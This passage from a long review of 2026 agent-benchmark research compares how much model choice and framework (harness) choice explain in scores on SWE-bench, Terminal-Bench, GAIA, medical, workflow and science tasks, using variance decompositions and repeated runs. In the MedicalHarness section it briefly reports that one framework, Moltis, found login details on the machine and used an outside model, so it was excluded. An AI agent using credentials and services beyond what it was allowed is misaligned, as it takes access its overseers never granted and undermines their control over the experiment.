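The fit to four coding benchmarks gives Claude Opus 4.6 an ability of 3.33, the framework ForgeCode 0.77, and the framework Terminus 2 −0.49. On a task of difficulty 3, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 75% chance of success in ForgeCode and 46% in Terminus 2. On an easy task of difficulty 0, the chances are 98% and 94%. The same difference in framework ability therefore changes the chance of success by 29 percentage points on the hard task and 4 on the easy one.

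The split lets Ge and colleagues combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, since individual models and frameworks recur more often than exact pairings do. It also lets them predict results for pairings that nobody has run. To test these predictions, they hid some agents whose model and framework both appeared elsewhere in the data, then measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, this was 93% of the time, compared with 85% for predictions that used only the average success rate on each task. The split improves the predictions, but results are predictable mostly because some tasks are harder than others.

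Ge and colleagues also checked their estimates of model ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers ran every model in one framework, Terminus 2. They estimated abilities from those runs alone, and then again from the full data, which had 38 models in 112 model-framework pairings. Because the full data included other frameworks, the second estimate had to separate model ability from the framework's effect. The two sets of model abilities had a correlation of 0.974.

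This is weaker support for the split than it appears. The estimates were bound to resemble each other because both sets of data include the Terminus 2 runs, about a third of the pairings. The average model had run in only two other frameworks, and Ge and colleagues suggest that this may explain the very high correlation, since so few frameworks per model barely test the formula. A correlation across models of very different strength is also a poor guide to differences between similar models. Even with a correlation of 0.974, the typical error is about 23% of the spread in ability (√(1 − 0.974²) ≈ 0.23), which is enough for neighbouring models to swap places.

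The estimates of framework ability are less reliable. Of the 72 frameworks in the combined data, 46 appear only once, which raises the same problem as models A and B. When a framework has run with only one model, the data determine only their combined ability, and the estimate attributes to the framework whatever the model's other runs don't explain. Ge and colleagues note that frameworks with a single run tend to get high estimates if the model was strong. AgentScope's first place in their ranking, and the order of the frameworks around it, are therefore weak grounds for a company's choice of framework.

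Adding the two abilities assumes that a framework multiplies every model's odds by the same factor on every task. It can't represent a framework that suits Claude models better than GPT models, or one that runs scientific code well but is poor at general command-line work. Claude Code, for example, has one of the lowest framework abilities, −0.71, because Opus 4.5 did better in several other frameworks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only one of the four benchmarks where Claude Code appears. On CORE-Bench, however, the same model did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Both results can be right, but a single framework ability can't account for both.

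Good predictions also don't prove that an agent's ability is the sum of its model's and its framework's. Ge and colleagues tried other formulas on SWE-bench Verified, including one that uses only the larger of the two abilities. It scored 0.937 on their measure of prediction, against 0.939 for the sum. The scores are almost the same, even though a better framework often makes no difference when only the larger ability counts. Nadgir and colleagues, who read the trajectories of agents on CORE-Bench, concluded that the two effects are "not cleanly separable", because the framework limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well the agent uses them. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail as companies train more models alongside specialised frameworks.

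### How far one model's score moves

We can learn something from leaderboards without assigning abilities. Guo and colleagues list scores for the same model in different frameworks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% in an early SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot. Both models date from 2024 and are now outdated.

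The gaps are smaller for later models on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 64.9% and 72.4% in open-source frameworks. Guo and colleagues also give a narrow range for Claude Opus, 73.2% to 77.6%, but it mixes Opus 4 with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5 alone, the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. Newer models may need less help from the framework with this kind of task, but the gaps could also be smaller because there are fewer frameworks to compare and scores near the top have less room to differ.

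On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gaps remained large for models released in early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 points |

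Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored lowest in a framework from their own developer. Among the 20 models with results in at least three frameworks, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and 14 models had a gap of 10 points or more. Changing the model within one framework can affect the score even more. In OpenAI's Codex, the score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

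Luck can't explain ranges this large. Official entries make five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 in all, so a score of 70% has a standard error of at most about 2.2 points from run-to-run luck. But the ranges don't isolate the framework's effect, because submissions can also differ in prompts, model settings and spending. With Opus 4.6, for example, Meta-Harness used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, nearly ten times the 79,000 that Terminus 2 used. A company that can't afford the extra input won't get the benefit that the table suggests.

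The range of a model's scores also tends to grow with the number of frameworks it has been tried in, and should be about 1.75 times as wide for nine frameworks as for three. Liu and colleagues found the largest range on SWE-bench Verified, 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had run in nine frameworks. The median range for all models with two or more frameworks was 15.6 points, while repeat submissions of the same framework and model had a median range of 5.4 points.

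### Does the ranking of models survive a change of framework?

Gundlach and colleagues write that on most benchmarks, the ranking of models depends heavily on the framework. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Across eight benchmarks and 33 frameworks, absolute scores are hard to predict for a new framework, but rank order "remains stable". Both findings can be right, mainly because the two papers measure different things.

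Ndzomga wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by running only some of the tasks. One test leaves out all the agents that use a particular framework, chooses tasks based on the other agents' results, and compares the left-out agents' ranking on those tasks with their ranking on the full benchmark. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate, with an R² of 0.65.

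This test never compares a model's rank in one framework with its rank in another. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 in framework 1, but 50, 60 and 70 in framework 2, so that their order reverses. A well-chosen half of the tasks could still reproduce the order within each framework, giving a rank correlation of 1 both times. Ndzomga's result is useful for ranking agents at lower cost, but it doesn't show that a model's rank carries over to a new framework.

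The shorter ranking also agrees more closely with the full one because the chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark and the same attempts count in both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, even a random selection of 39 of the 89 tasks gave an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

In an appendix, Ndzomga suggests two reasons why models might keep their order across frameworks: a framework can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and most frameworks may suit all models about equally well. The data don't test either explanation. The first is still plausible, and it suggests another way to reconcile the two findings. Large gaps between models may persist when the framework changes, while closely matched models swap places. A leaderboard with both very old and very new models would then look stable overall, even if the order of its top five depended on the framework.

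The data from Gundlach and colleagues are less dramatic than their main text suggests. Their appendix says that most pairs of frameworks preserve the ranking of models "moderately well". The order largely holds on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. On GAIA, two models have only about a 58% chance of keeping their order, which is close to chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code is negative, but this comparison involves very few models. The Princeton team published scores for four models, and two of the six possible pairs keep their order.

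Some of the reordering is probably luck, since most of these scores come from a single run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of three models in four frameworks, with 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench per pairing. A model's score varied by up to 27 points between frameworks. But one of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs scored 73% the first time and 87% when repeated without any changes. With that much noise, two evenly matched models would often swap places between runs, even in the same framework.

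Hardy and colleagues come closest to answering the question directly. They estimate how well the rankings from two randomly chosen frameworks would agree if the models and tasks stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three frameworks, and the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web is almost 0 to 0.58. The high estimate for CORE-Bench Hard is compatible with the negative correlation there because it draws on 34 models of widely varying strength, while Claude Code had run only a few Claude models.

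### What more runs would settle

The same leaderboard can be reliable for comparing whole agents but unreliable for comparing models. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across the nine benchmarks, it ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for whole agents but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. The scores are therefore a more reliable guide for a buyer choosing between Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent and GPT-5 in SWE-agent than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

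Adding tasks wouldn't help the researcher much. In a simplified form, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

M / (M + I / number of frameworks + T / number of tasks)

Here M is the lasting variation between models, I is the variation from interactions between model and framework, and T is the variation that more tasks would average out. Adding tasks shrinks only T. On Online Mind2Web, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153, and the gain would not exceed 0.1 on any benchmark. Shrinking the interaction term requires running the same models in more frameworks.

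Spreading runs over more benchmarks helps if the aim is to rank models on varied work. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with $47,000 for running all the tasks.

They also compared their adjusted model scores with rankings on four outside benchmarks. On average, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for plain averages of the leaderboard scores. Three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models. The fourth, SWE-bench Verified, involves 20, and the adjusted scores did better there too (0.77 against 0.57). Incomplete tables can therefore give a rough ranking of models if enough runs connect the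 models. But for many neighbouring pairs in the adjusted ranking, either model is about equally likely to be the better one.

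## Experiments that cross models with frameworks on general and medical tasks

Leaderboards can't separate the effects of models from those of frameworks, mainly because some model-framework pairings are missing. If every model runs in every framework on the same tasks, plain averages are mostly enough to separate them. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. Where the models differed widely in ability, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. Among closely matched models, the framework often mattered as much or more, and the best framework usually depended on the model.

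### Splitting a grid into four parts

When each pair of model and framework has run several times, every score is exactly

score = overall average + model effect + framework effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

A model's effect is its average score across all frameworks and runs, minus the overall average. A framework's effect is calculated the same way, across all models and runs. Adding the two effects to the overall average predicts a score for each model-framework pair, and the interaction is the difference between the pair's actual average and that prediction. The last term is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average.

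The four parts can be compared by squaring each term and adding up the squares over all the runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding prove, in their study of medical tasks, that the four sums add up to the total variation around the overall average. The cross terms vanish as long as every model-framework pair has the same number of runs, because the model effects and the framework effects each sum to zero.

The smallest possible case has two models, two frameworks and one run per pair.

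| | Framework 1 | Framework 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Average | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The model effects are +2.5 and −2.5, so their sum of squares is 4 × 2.5² = 25. Both framework effects are zero. Together, the effects predict a score of 55 for model A and 50 for model B in either framework. Every actual score differs from its prediction by 5 points, so the interaction's sum of squares is 4 × 5² = 100. The model therefore accounts for 20% of the total of 125, the interaction for 80% and the framework for none.

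Model A leads by 15 points in framework 1 but trails by 5 in framework 2, so the ranking reverses. Someone who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that the choice of framework makes no difference.

One run per pair isn't enough to tell whether those 5-point misses are a real interaction or luck. Suppose each pair is run twice, with one score 3 points above the score given earlier and the other 3 points below. Over the eight runs, the sums of squares are 50 for the model (16%), 200 for the interaction (62%) and 8 × 3² = 72 for run-to-run variation (22%). Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck on the model, framework and interaction figures but doesn't remove it. In a grid of five models, five frameworks and three runs per pair with no real differences, the interaction would still account for about 22% of the variation on average, and the model and the framework for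 about 5% each.

Some papers instead report a ratio. The numerator is the variance of each model's scores across frameworks, averaged over the models. The denominator is the variance of each framework's scores across models, averaged over the frameworks. In the example, these are 25 and 31.25, so the ratio is 0.8. The framework has no effect on average, but the ratio is still close to 1 because the interaction between models and frameworks adds to both variances. Wang, Zhao and Ding also prove that the ratio exceeds 1 only when the framework's own sum of squares is larger than the model's.

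### Five models in three frameworks on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three frameworks on 139 general-assistant questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

The first framework, ReAct, is the usual loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model serves as a planner that writes a plan, an actor that carries it out, and a rater that checks the answer and can require more work. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt with no check on the answer. The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions, excluding attempts that a provider's software defect cut short.

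| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the framework. The framework's effect did differ significantly between models, but Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap between frameworks. On the 53 easier questions, the prediction held within the Claude family, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace also expected planning ahead to help most on questions with attached documents. It did not, but only 16 questions had them.

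The 28-point gap for Opus is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it combines the effect of planning and checking with the effect of different tools. ReAct came with a web browser that the model navigates page by page, while the other two frameworks had a search tool and a text editor.

Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so comparing those two is fairer. Opus and Sonnet each scored within 4 points of the same result in both frameworks. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. This is the experiment's best evidence of an interaction between model and framework. It also partly supports the failed prediction, since the weakest Claude model was the only one in its family whose score changed much, but the result for Gemini, a flagship model, still does not fit.

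The software defect is the other problem. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published software could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning frameworks. If these attempts count as wrong, the gap for Opus halves to 14 points. Leaving them out probably makes the gap too large, because the defect occurred when a model fetched web pages late in a long run. It would therefore have removed many attempts at hard questions from the planning frameworks, while ReAct's attempts at the same questions still counted. Of the 30 combinations of model, framework and difficulty level, 15 are incomplete, and all 15 involve Claude models.

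Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before acting, but switched this off because the cost was hard to predict. A framework that makes the model write a plan may help more when the model can't plan on its own first, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

On the harder questions, the planning frameworks made fewer tool calls per attempt, averaging 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, compared with 22 for ReAct. When a tool call failed, Planner-Actor-Rater still reached the right answer 57% of the time and planner-then-executor 51%, compared with 38% for ReAct. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate pair on the harder questions and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater was the most expensive, at $1.20, partly because Starace paid for attempts that the defect cut off.

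### Medical tasks, one mechanism at a time

MedicalHarness is the best-controlled grid. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five frameworks on 107 tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. They hosted the models themselves so that no provider could change one partway through. They also routed every model call through a program that recorded it. The records showed that a sixth framework, Moltis, had answered with an outside model after finding login details on the machine, so they excluded Moltis.

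There are four kinds of task: calculating clinical risk scores from a patient's record, finding one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations, working through clinical data (for example, to find every trial a patient qualifies for), and handling insurance denials and referrals in a web browser. The table breaks down the variation in scores.

| Kind of task | Model | Framework | Interaction | Run-to-run |
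|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the framework and its interaction with the model account for 24% of the variation, which Wang, Zhao and Ding round to a quarter. That is probably somewhat high, because with only three runs per pair, chance still contributes to every column. In a grid of this size, chance adds about 0.32 points to the interaction for each point of run-to-run variation. On the data workflows, it adds 12.7 of the interaction's 14.1 points, so there may be hardly any real interaction. Subtracting the effect of chance from the framework and interaction columns lowers their combined share from 24% to about 17%.

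No framework was consistently best. On clinical calculation, Hermes led with three of the models, Claude Code with one and Codex with one. Most leads were small, and only 2 of the 20 were clearly larger than the choice of tasks could explain, both for Claude Code with the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the main grid, even the best pair of framework and model earned only 16% of the credit on calculations and passed only 10% of the data workflows, so those results show little about agents that are good at such work.

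Much of the difference between frameworks came from how often the agent delivered an answer. With Qwen3.6-35B, the framework ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit on 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually returned an answer. On calculations and record searches, the share of runs with an answer varied between frameworks by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every framework answered, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. That gap was large in relative terms on the calculations, where Qwen's scores on these shared questions ranged from 10% to 16%.

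Comparing whole products can't show which of their features matter, so Wang, Zhao and Ding built a simple framework and switched off one mechanism at a time. The first mechanism summarizes old steps when the context fills up, the second keeps a written plan in the model's context, and the third lists all the tools directly, whereas some frameworks make the model search for them. The table shows the change in score, in points, for two of the four kinds of task.

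| | Qwen3.6, long records | Qwen3.6, browser | GPT-OSS, long records | GPT-OSS, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with everything on | 88% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| Without summaries | −12 | −39 | +6 | −17 |
| Without a plan | −4 | 0 | −1 | −18 |
| Without direct tool listing | −14 | 0 | −6 | −15 |

Of these changes, only those of 12 points or more are statistically clear. Summaries matter most on long browser tasks. Without them, 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs exceeded the input limit and stopped, but the researchers had deliberately set that limit low so that summaries would be used. At full context size, the commercial and open-source frameworks summarized in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarizing can explain little of the difference between those frameworks.

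Without the plan, GPT-OSS's typical browser run fell from about 176 steps to 63, and the model completed almost no tasks. Qwen's browser score did not change. On the calculations, Qwen failed to deliver a valid answer in 47 of 96 runs without the plan, compared with 24 with it, but its score hardly changed.

When the tools were hidden, the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. Both models found the right tool but called it by its own name, which the framework rejected. Qwen did this in 95 of 96 calculation runs and used three times as many tokens for the same score.

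The same flaw affects Hermes, which hides its tools by default. Turning that feature off raised the number of browser tasks Qwen completed from 2 to 6 of 12. GPT-OSS then used the browser in all 24 runs, up from 3, but still completed no tasks. A better framework can remove an obstacle, but it raises the score only if the model can complete the rest of the task. Much of the interaction between model and framework in these grids probably comes from cases like this.

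### Workflow, science and customer-service tasks

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven frameworks on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, reviewing expense policies and updating code. Programs check the finished files and give credit for each correct part, but breaking a safety rule reduces the score to zero.

In one task, the agent collects application documents from several people. One of them has sent a revised résumé, while a declaration sent earlier is still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Hermes, downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent a needless reminder. In the framework Goose, it kept both documents and sent no reminder. Each pair of model and framework tried each task only once, so this difference might disappear in a second run.

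For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst framework was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, because the model did very badly in Goose and Nanobot. In Goose, it repeatedly called a "read" tool that the framework does not have. Other models read files through the command line instead. Across the whole grid, the model accounts for 51% of the variation, the framework for 11%, and the interaction between them, together with luck, for 38%. Qwen was responsible for most of the interaction, as the figures without it are 71%, 11% and 17%.

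The choice of framework matters more when only fully completed tasks count. GLM-5.3 completed every part of the task 22.3% of the time in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode, a 13.5-point difference. If all seven frameworks were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at most 7 or 8 points on average. Yao and colleagues also used some of the tasks to choose the best framework for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one framework for all ten models, this left the average score practically unchanged and raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points, a smaller gain than the largest gaps might lead a buyer to expect.

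On scientific work, the interaction between model and framework was larger than the difference between models. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 research tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, often with raw or imperfect data. It ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and scored the results out of 100.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
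| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 |

The two frameworks have almost the same average, 37.1 and 37.2, much as in the two-by-two example. The framework alone therefore explains practically none of the variation in scores, while the model explains 47% and the interaction between model and framework explains 53%. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash is nearly tied for first place in Claude Code but comes last in Codex. Each pair has only one score, so the 53% includes random variation, though the swings of 14 and 15 points are large for an average over 98 tasks.

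The grading in SciWorkBench may also be biased. An agent made of Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol applies the experts' checklists, and the same pair tops the full ranking of 13 agents with 57.38, followed by Opus 5 in Claude Code with 57.31. The developers removed model names from the material it grades, but a model may still give higher scores to work that resembles its own, and even a slight preference could account for the 0.07-point lead.

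*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* crosses frameworks with models on only a handful of τ-bench tasks, so its results reveal little. One score rose from 73% to 87% when the test was rerun unchanged. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one framework and finished last in another. The paper attributes 2.9% of the variation in scores to frameworks and 0.8% to models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Chance alone would tend to favour frameworks by about three to two, because the experiment has four frameworks and only three models.

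### Does the framework matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) argues that on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, changing the framework often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. It supports this with a theoretical argument, an experiment and a collection of published results.

The theoretical argument treats the framework as a controller that regulates the model as a thermostat regulates a heater. Because the framework builds everything the model sees, it determines whether relevant information stays in the model's context, how quickly a failed command is reported to the model, and whether the model can return to an earlier state. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on this view it does not improve how the system responds to them.

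How well an agent recovers also depends on the model. In Harness-Bench, when the Goose framework lacked a tool, several models switched to the command line, but Qwen did not.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three frameworks on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal framework keeps the whole history in view and does not retry. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one also checks each step and can return to an earlier state.

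| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Framework variance is 7.8 times model variance in this experiment. The framework accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3%, and their interaction, together with some chance variation, for 9%. The two runs of each model-framework pair never differed by more than one task, so the gains from the full framework are not due to chance.

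However, the design makes a result like this likely, because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three frameworks to differ in quality. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

They say their thesis would fail if an experiment with comparable models and long tasks found that scores vary more between models than between frameworks. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other grids, with the ratio of framework variance to model variance in the last column. Where a grid has enough closely matched models, the table also gives results for those models alone. The row for all five models on GAIA adds up to 101% because of rounding.

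| Grid | Model | Framework | Interaction and luck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalHarness, five models | 58% | 12% | 30% | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| GAIA, harder questions, five models | 75% | 13% | 13% | 0.3 |
| GAIA, three flagship models | 5% | 62% | 33% | 2.5 |
| Harness-Bench, ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Harness-Bench, eight hosted models | 31% | 28% | 41% | 1.0 |
| SciWorkBench, four models | 47% | 0% | 53% | 0.5 |
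| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |

When the models vary widely in strength, the choice of model explains more of the variation in scores than the choice of framework, as on Agents' Last Exam. When only strong, closely matched models remain, the framework explains as much or more. The three flagship models on GAIA offer only weak support for this pattern, because Starace's frameworks had different tools, and counting the attempts lost to the software defect as wrong would lower the ratio of the framework's share to the model's from 2.5 to 0.5. The eight hosted models on Harness-Bench are a better test. The two choices matter about equally on that benchmark, and much of the framework's share comes from Nanobot, which did badly with most models.

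The weaker form of the thesis therefore holds, that the framework can matter as much as the choice among similar models. This is nearly true by definition, since models with similar scores can't differ much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "comparable" still has no good definition, because the leaderboards needed to decide which models are comparable also mix models with frameworks.

The framework variance depends just as much on which frameworks are tested. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports an extreme case, in which agents had to download pages of trade records despite failed requests and duplicates. In one framework, ordinary code handled the retries and removed the duplicates, and all seven models submitted identical, perfect data. In another framework, which left this work to the model, four models were still perfect, but GPT-4o fell to 40%, and GPT-4o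 mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

The published results that Zhang and colleagues cite are weaker support than the experiments, partly because several come from companies with something to sell. Their reports may well be accurate, but companies rarely publish changes that had no effect. Morph reports that adding WarpGrep, its own search tool, raises scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points. LangChain, which develops agent frameworks, reports a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after it reworked its own framework. The cloud company Vercel says its agent went from 80% to 100% when it removed 13 of 15 tools.

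Another of their comparisons sets the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on Morph's leaderboard, all run in a shared framework, against the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gains in Claude Code. The spread was bound to be small because the top six entries on any ranking will be close together. A fair comparison would also need Claude Code scores for all six models.

### What a benchmark should disclose

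Zhang and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the thesis. Even if models mattered far more than frameworks on average, SciWorkBench shows that changing the framework can move a model from near the top to the bottom, so readers need to know which framework produced a score. The proposal combines a standard description of the framework with the two designs they accept for comparing models, the single fixed framework and the full grid.

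The description is a card with seven headings: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. For the full framework in the experiment, the card lists limits of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, an input cap of 32,000 tokens, and three retries with a growing delay between them. According to the card, the framework also summarizes older steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones, and can go back up to three saved states.

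Details like these can decide a result. OpenClaw's default output limit cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 calculation tasks in MedicalHarness, so Wang, Zhao and Ding raised it before the main runs. They also raised ZeroClaw's limit on rounds of tool use from about 11 to 200. Without those changes, scores reported under the same framework names would have meant something quite different. The card's minimum fields omit an obvious item, the framework's version number, which can change during a study. Claude Code updated itself several times during the medical study.

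When a benchmark compares models in only one framework, the choice of framework can determine which model scores higher. On SciWorkBench, GLM-5.3-Flash scores 25 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code but 5 points lower in Codex.

A full grid needs at least two models and two frameworks. The frameworks have to differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the history or report errors. Besides the variances and the number of ranking reversals, Zhang and colleagues want benchmark developers to report how large the interaction is compared with luck:

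interaction sum of squares ÷ (interaction sum of squares + run-to-run sum of squares)

In the two-by-two example with two runs per pair, this is 200 ÷ (200 + 72), or 74%. Calculating it requires at least two runs per pair, and it tends to come out too high in small grids. The ranking can stay the same even when the value is large, because one model can lead with every framework but by very different margins.

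A grid can be inexpensive if the tasks are short. Zhang and colleagues list $216 in model costs for the final runs of their nine pairs, about half the average cost of running one agent once on the live-website benchmark Online Mind2Web.

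## Coding experiments that compare a framework swap with a repeated run

Running each model once in each framework gives only weak evidence about their differences, because scores vary even when the same pairing is repeated. This variation is easiest to measure in coding, where tests can grade hundreds of tasks automatically. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two frameworks. Pass rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model favour its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. If a score rises by two or three points after a framework swap, the new framework may therefore have made no difference.

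### Seven models in three frameworks

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compare the effect of swapping frameworks with the difference between repeated runs of the same framework. If replacing Claude Code with OpenCode changes a score no more than rerunning Claude Code does, the change is weak evidence about either framework. They tested these two frameworks and mini-SWE-agent, largely as their developers ship them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarizes the history. The other two add tools for reading and editing files, send much longer instructions, and summarize the history when it gets too long.

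The seven models range from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Liu and Han hosted themselves, to Claude Opus 5.5. All seven attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour. Four also attempted 447 easier tasks, 445 of which the tests could score. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each configuration passed, with reruns after the commas. In two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs, technical faults left 43 or 44 tasks to score.

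| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three frameworks scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the remaining one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the frameworks were within 1.5 points of each other, too close to tell apart. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks in the first run, but all three frameworks passed 24 tasks in the second.

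A single run can mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent passed 368 tasks and OpenCode passed 369 in the first run. In the second, they passed 360 and 375, a statistically significant gap of 3.4 points. Someone who had done only the second run could have published that gap as a framework effect. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

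Liu and Han compared three pairs of frameworks on each of four models, making twelve comparisons on the larger set. In eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lay between −5 and +5 points, which let them rule out a larger gap in either direction. This is much stronger evidence that two frameworks perform similarly than simply not finding a difference, which would happen with almost any two frameworks if the experiment were small enough. The other four comparisons all involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code starts every request with about 20 times as much text.

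DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran twice in each framework on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 hard questions about financial data. On the spreadsheets, all six runs scored between 87.0% and 88.8%. On the data questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. These results come from one model, so they are weak evidence about work other than coding.

### Flipped tasks and statistical power

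Suppose that, out of n tasks, b pass only in the first of two runs and c only in the second. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n

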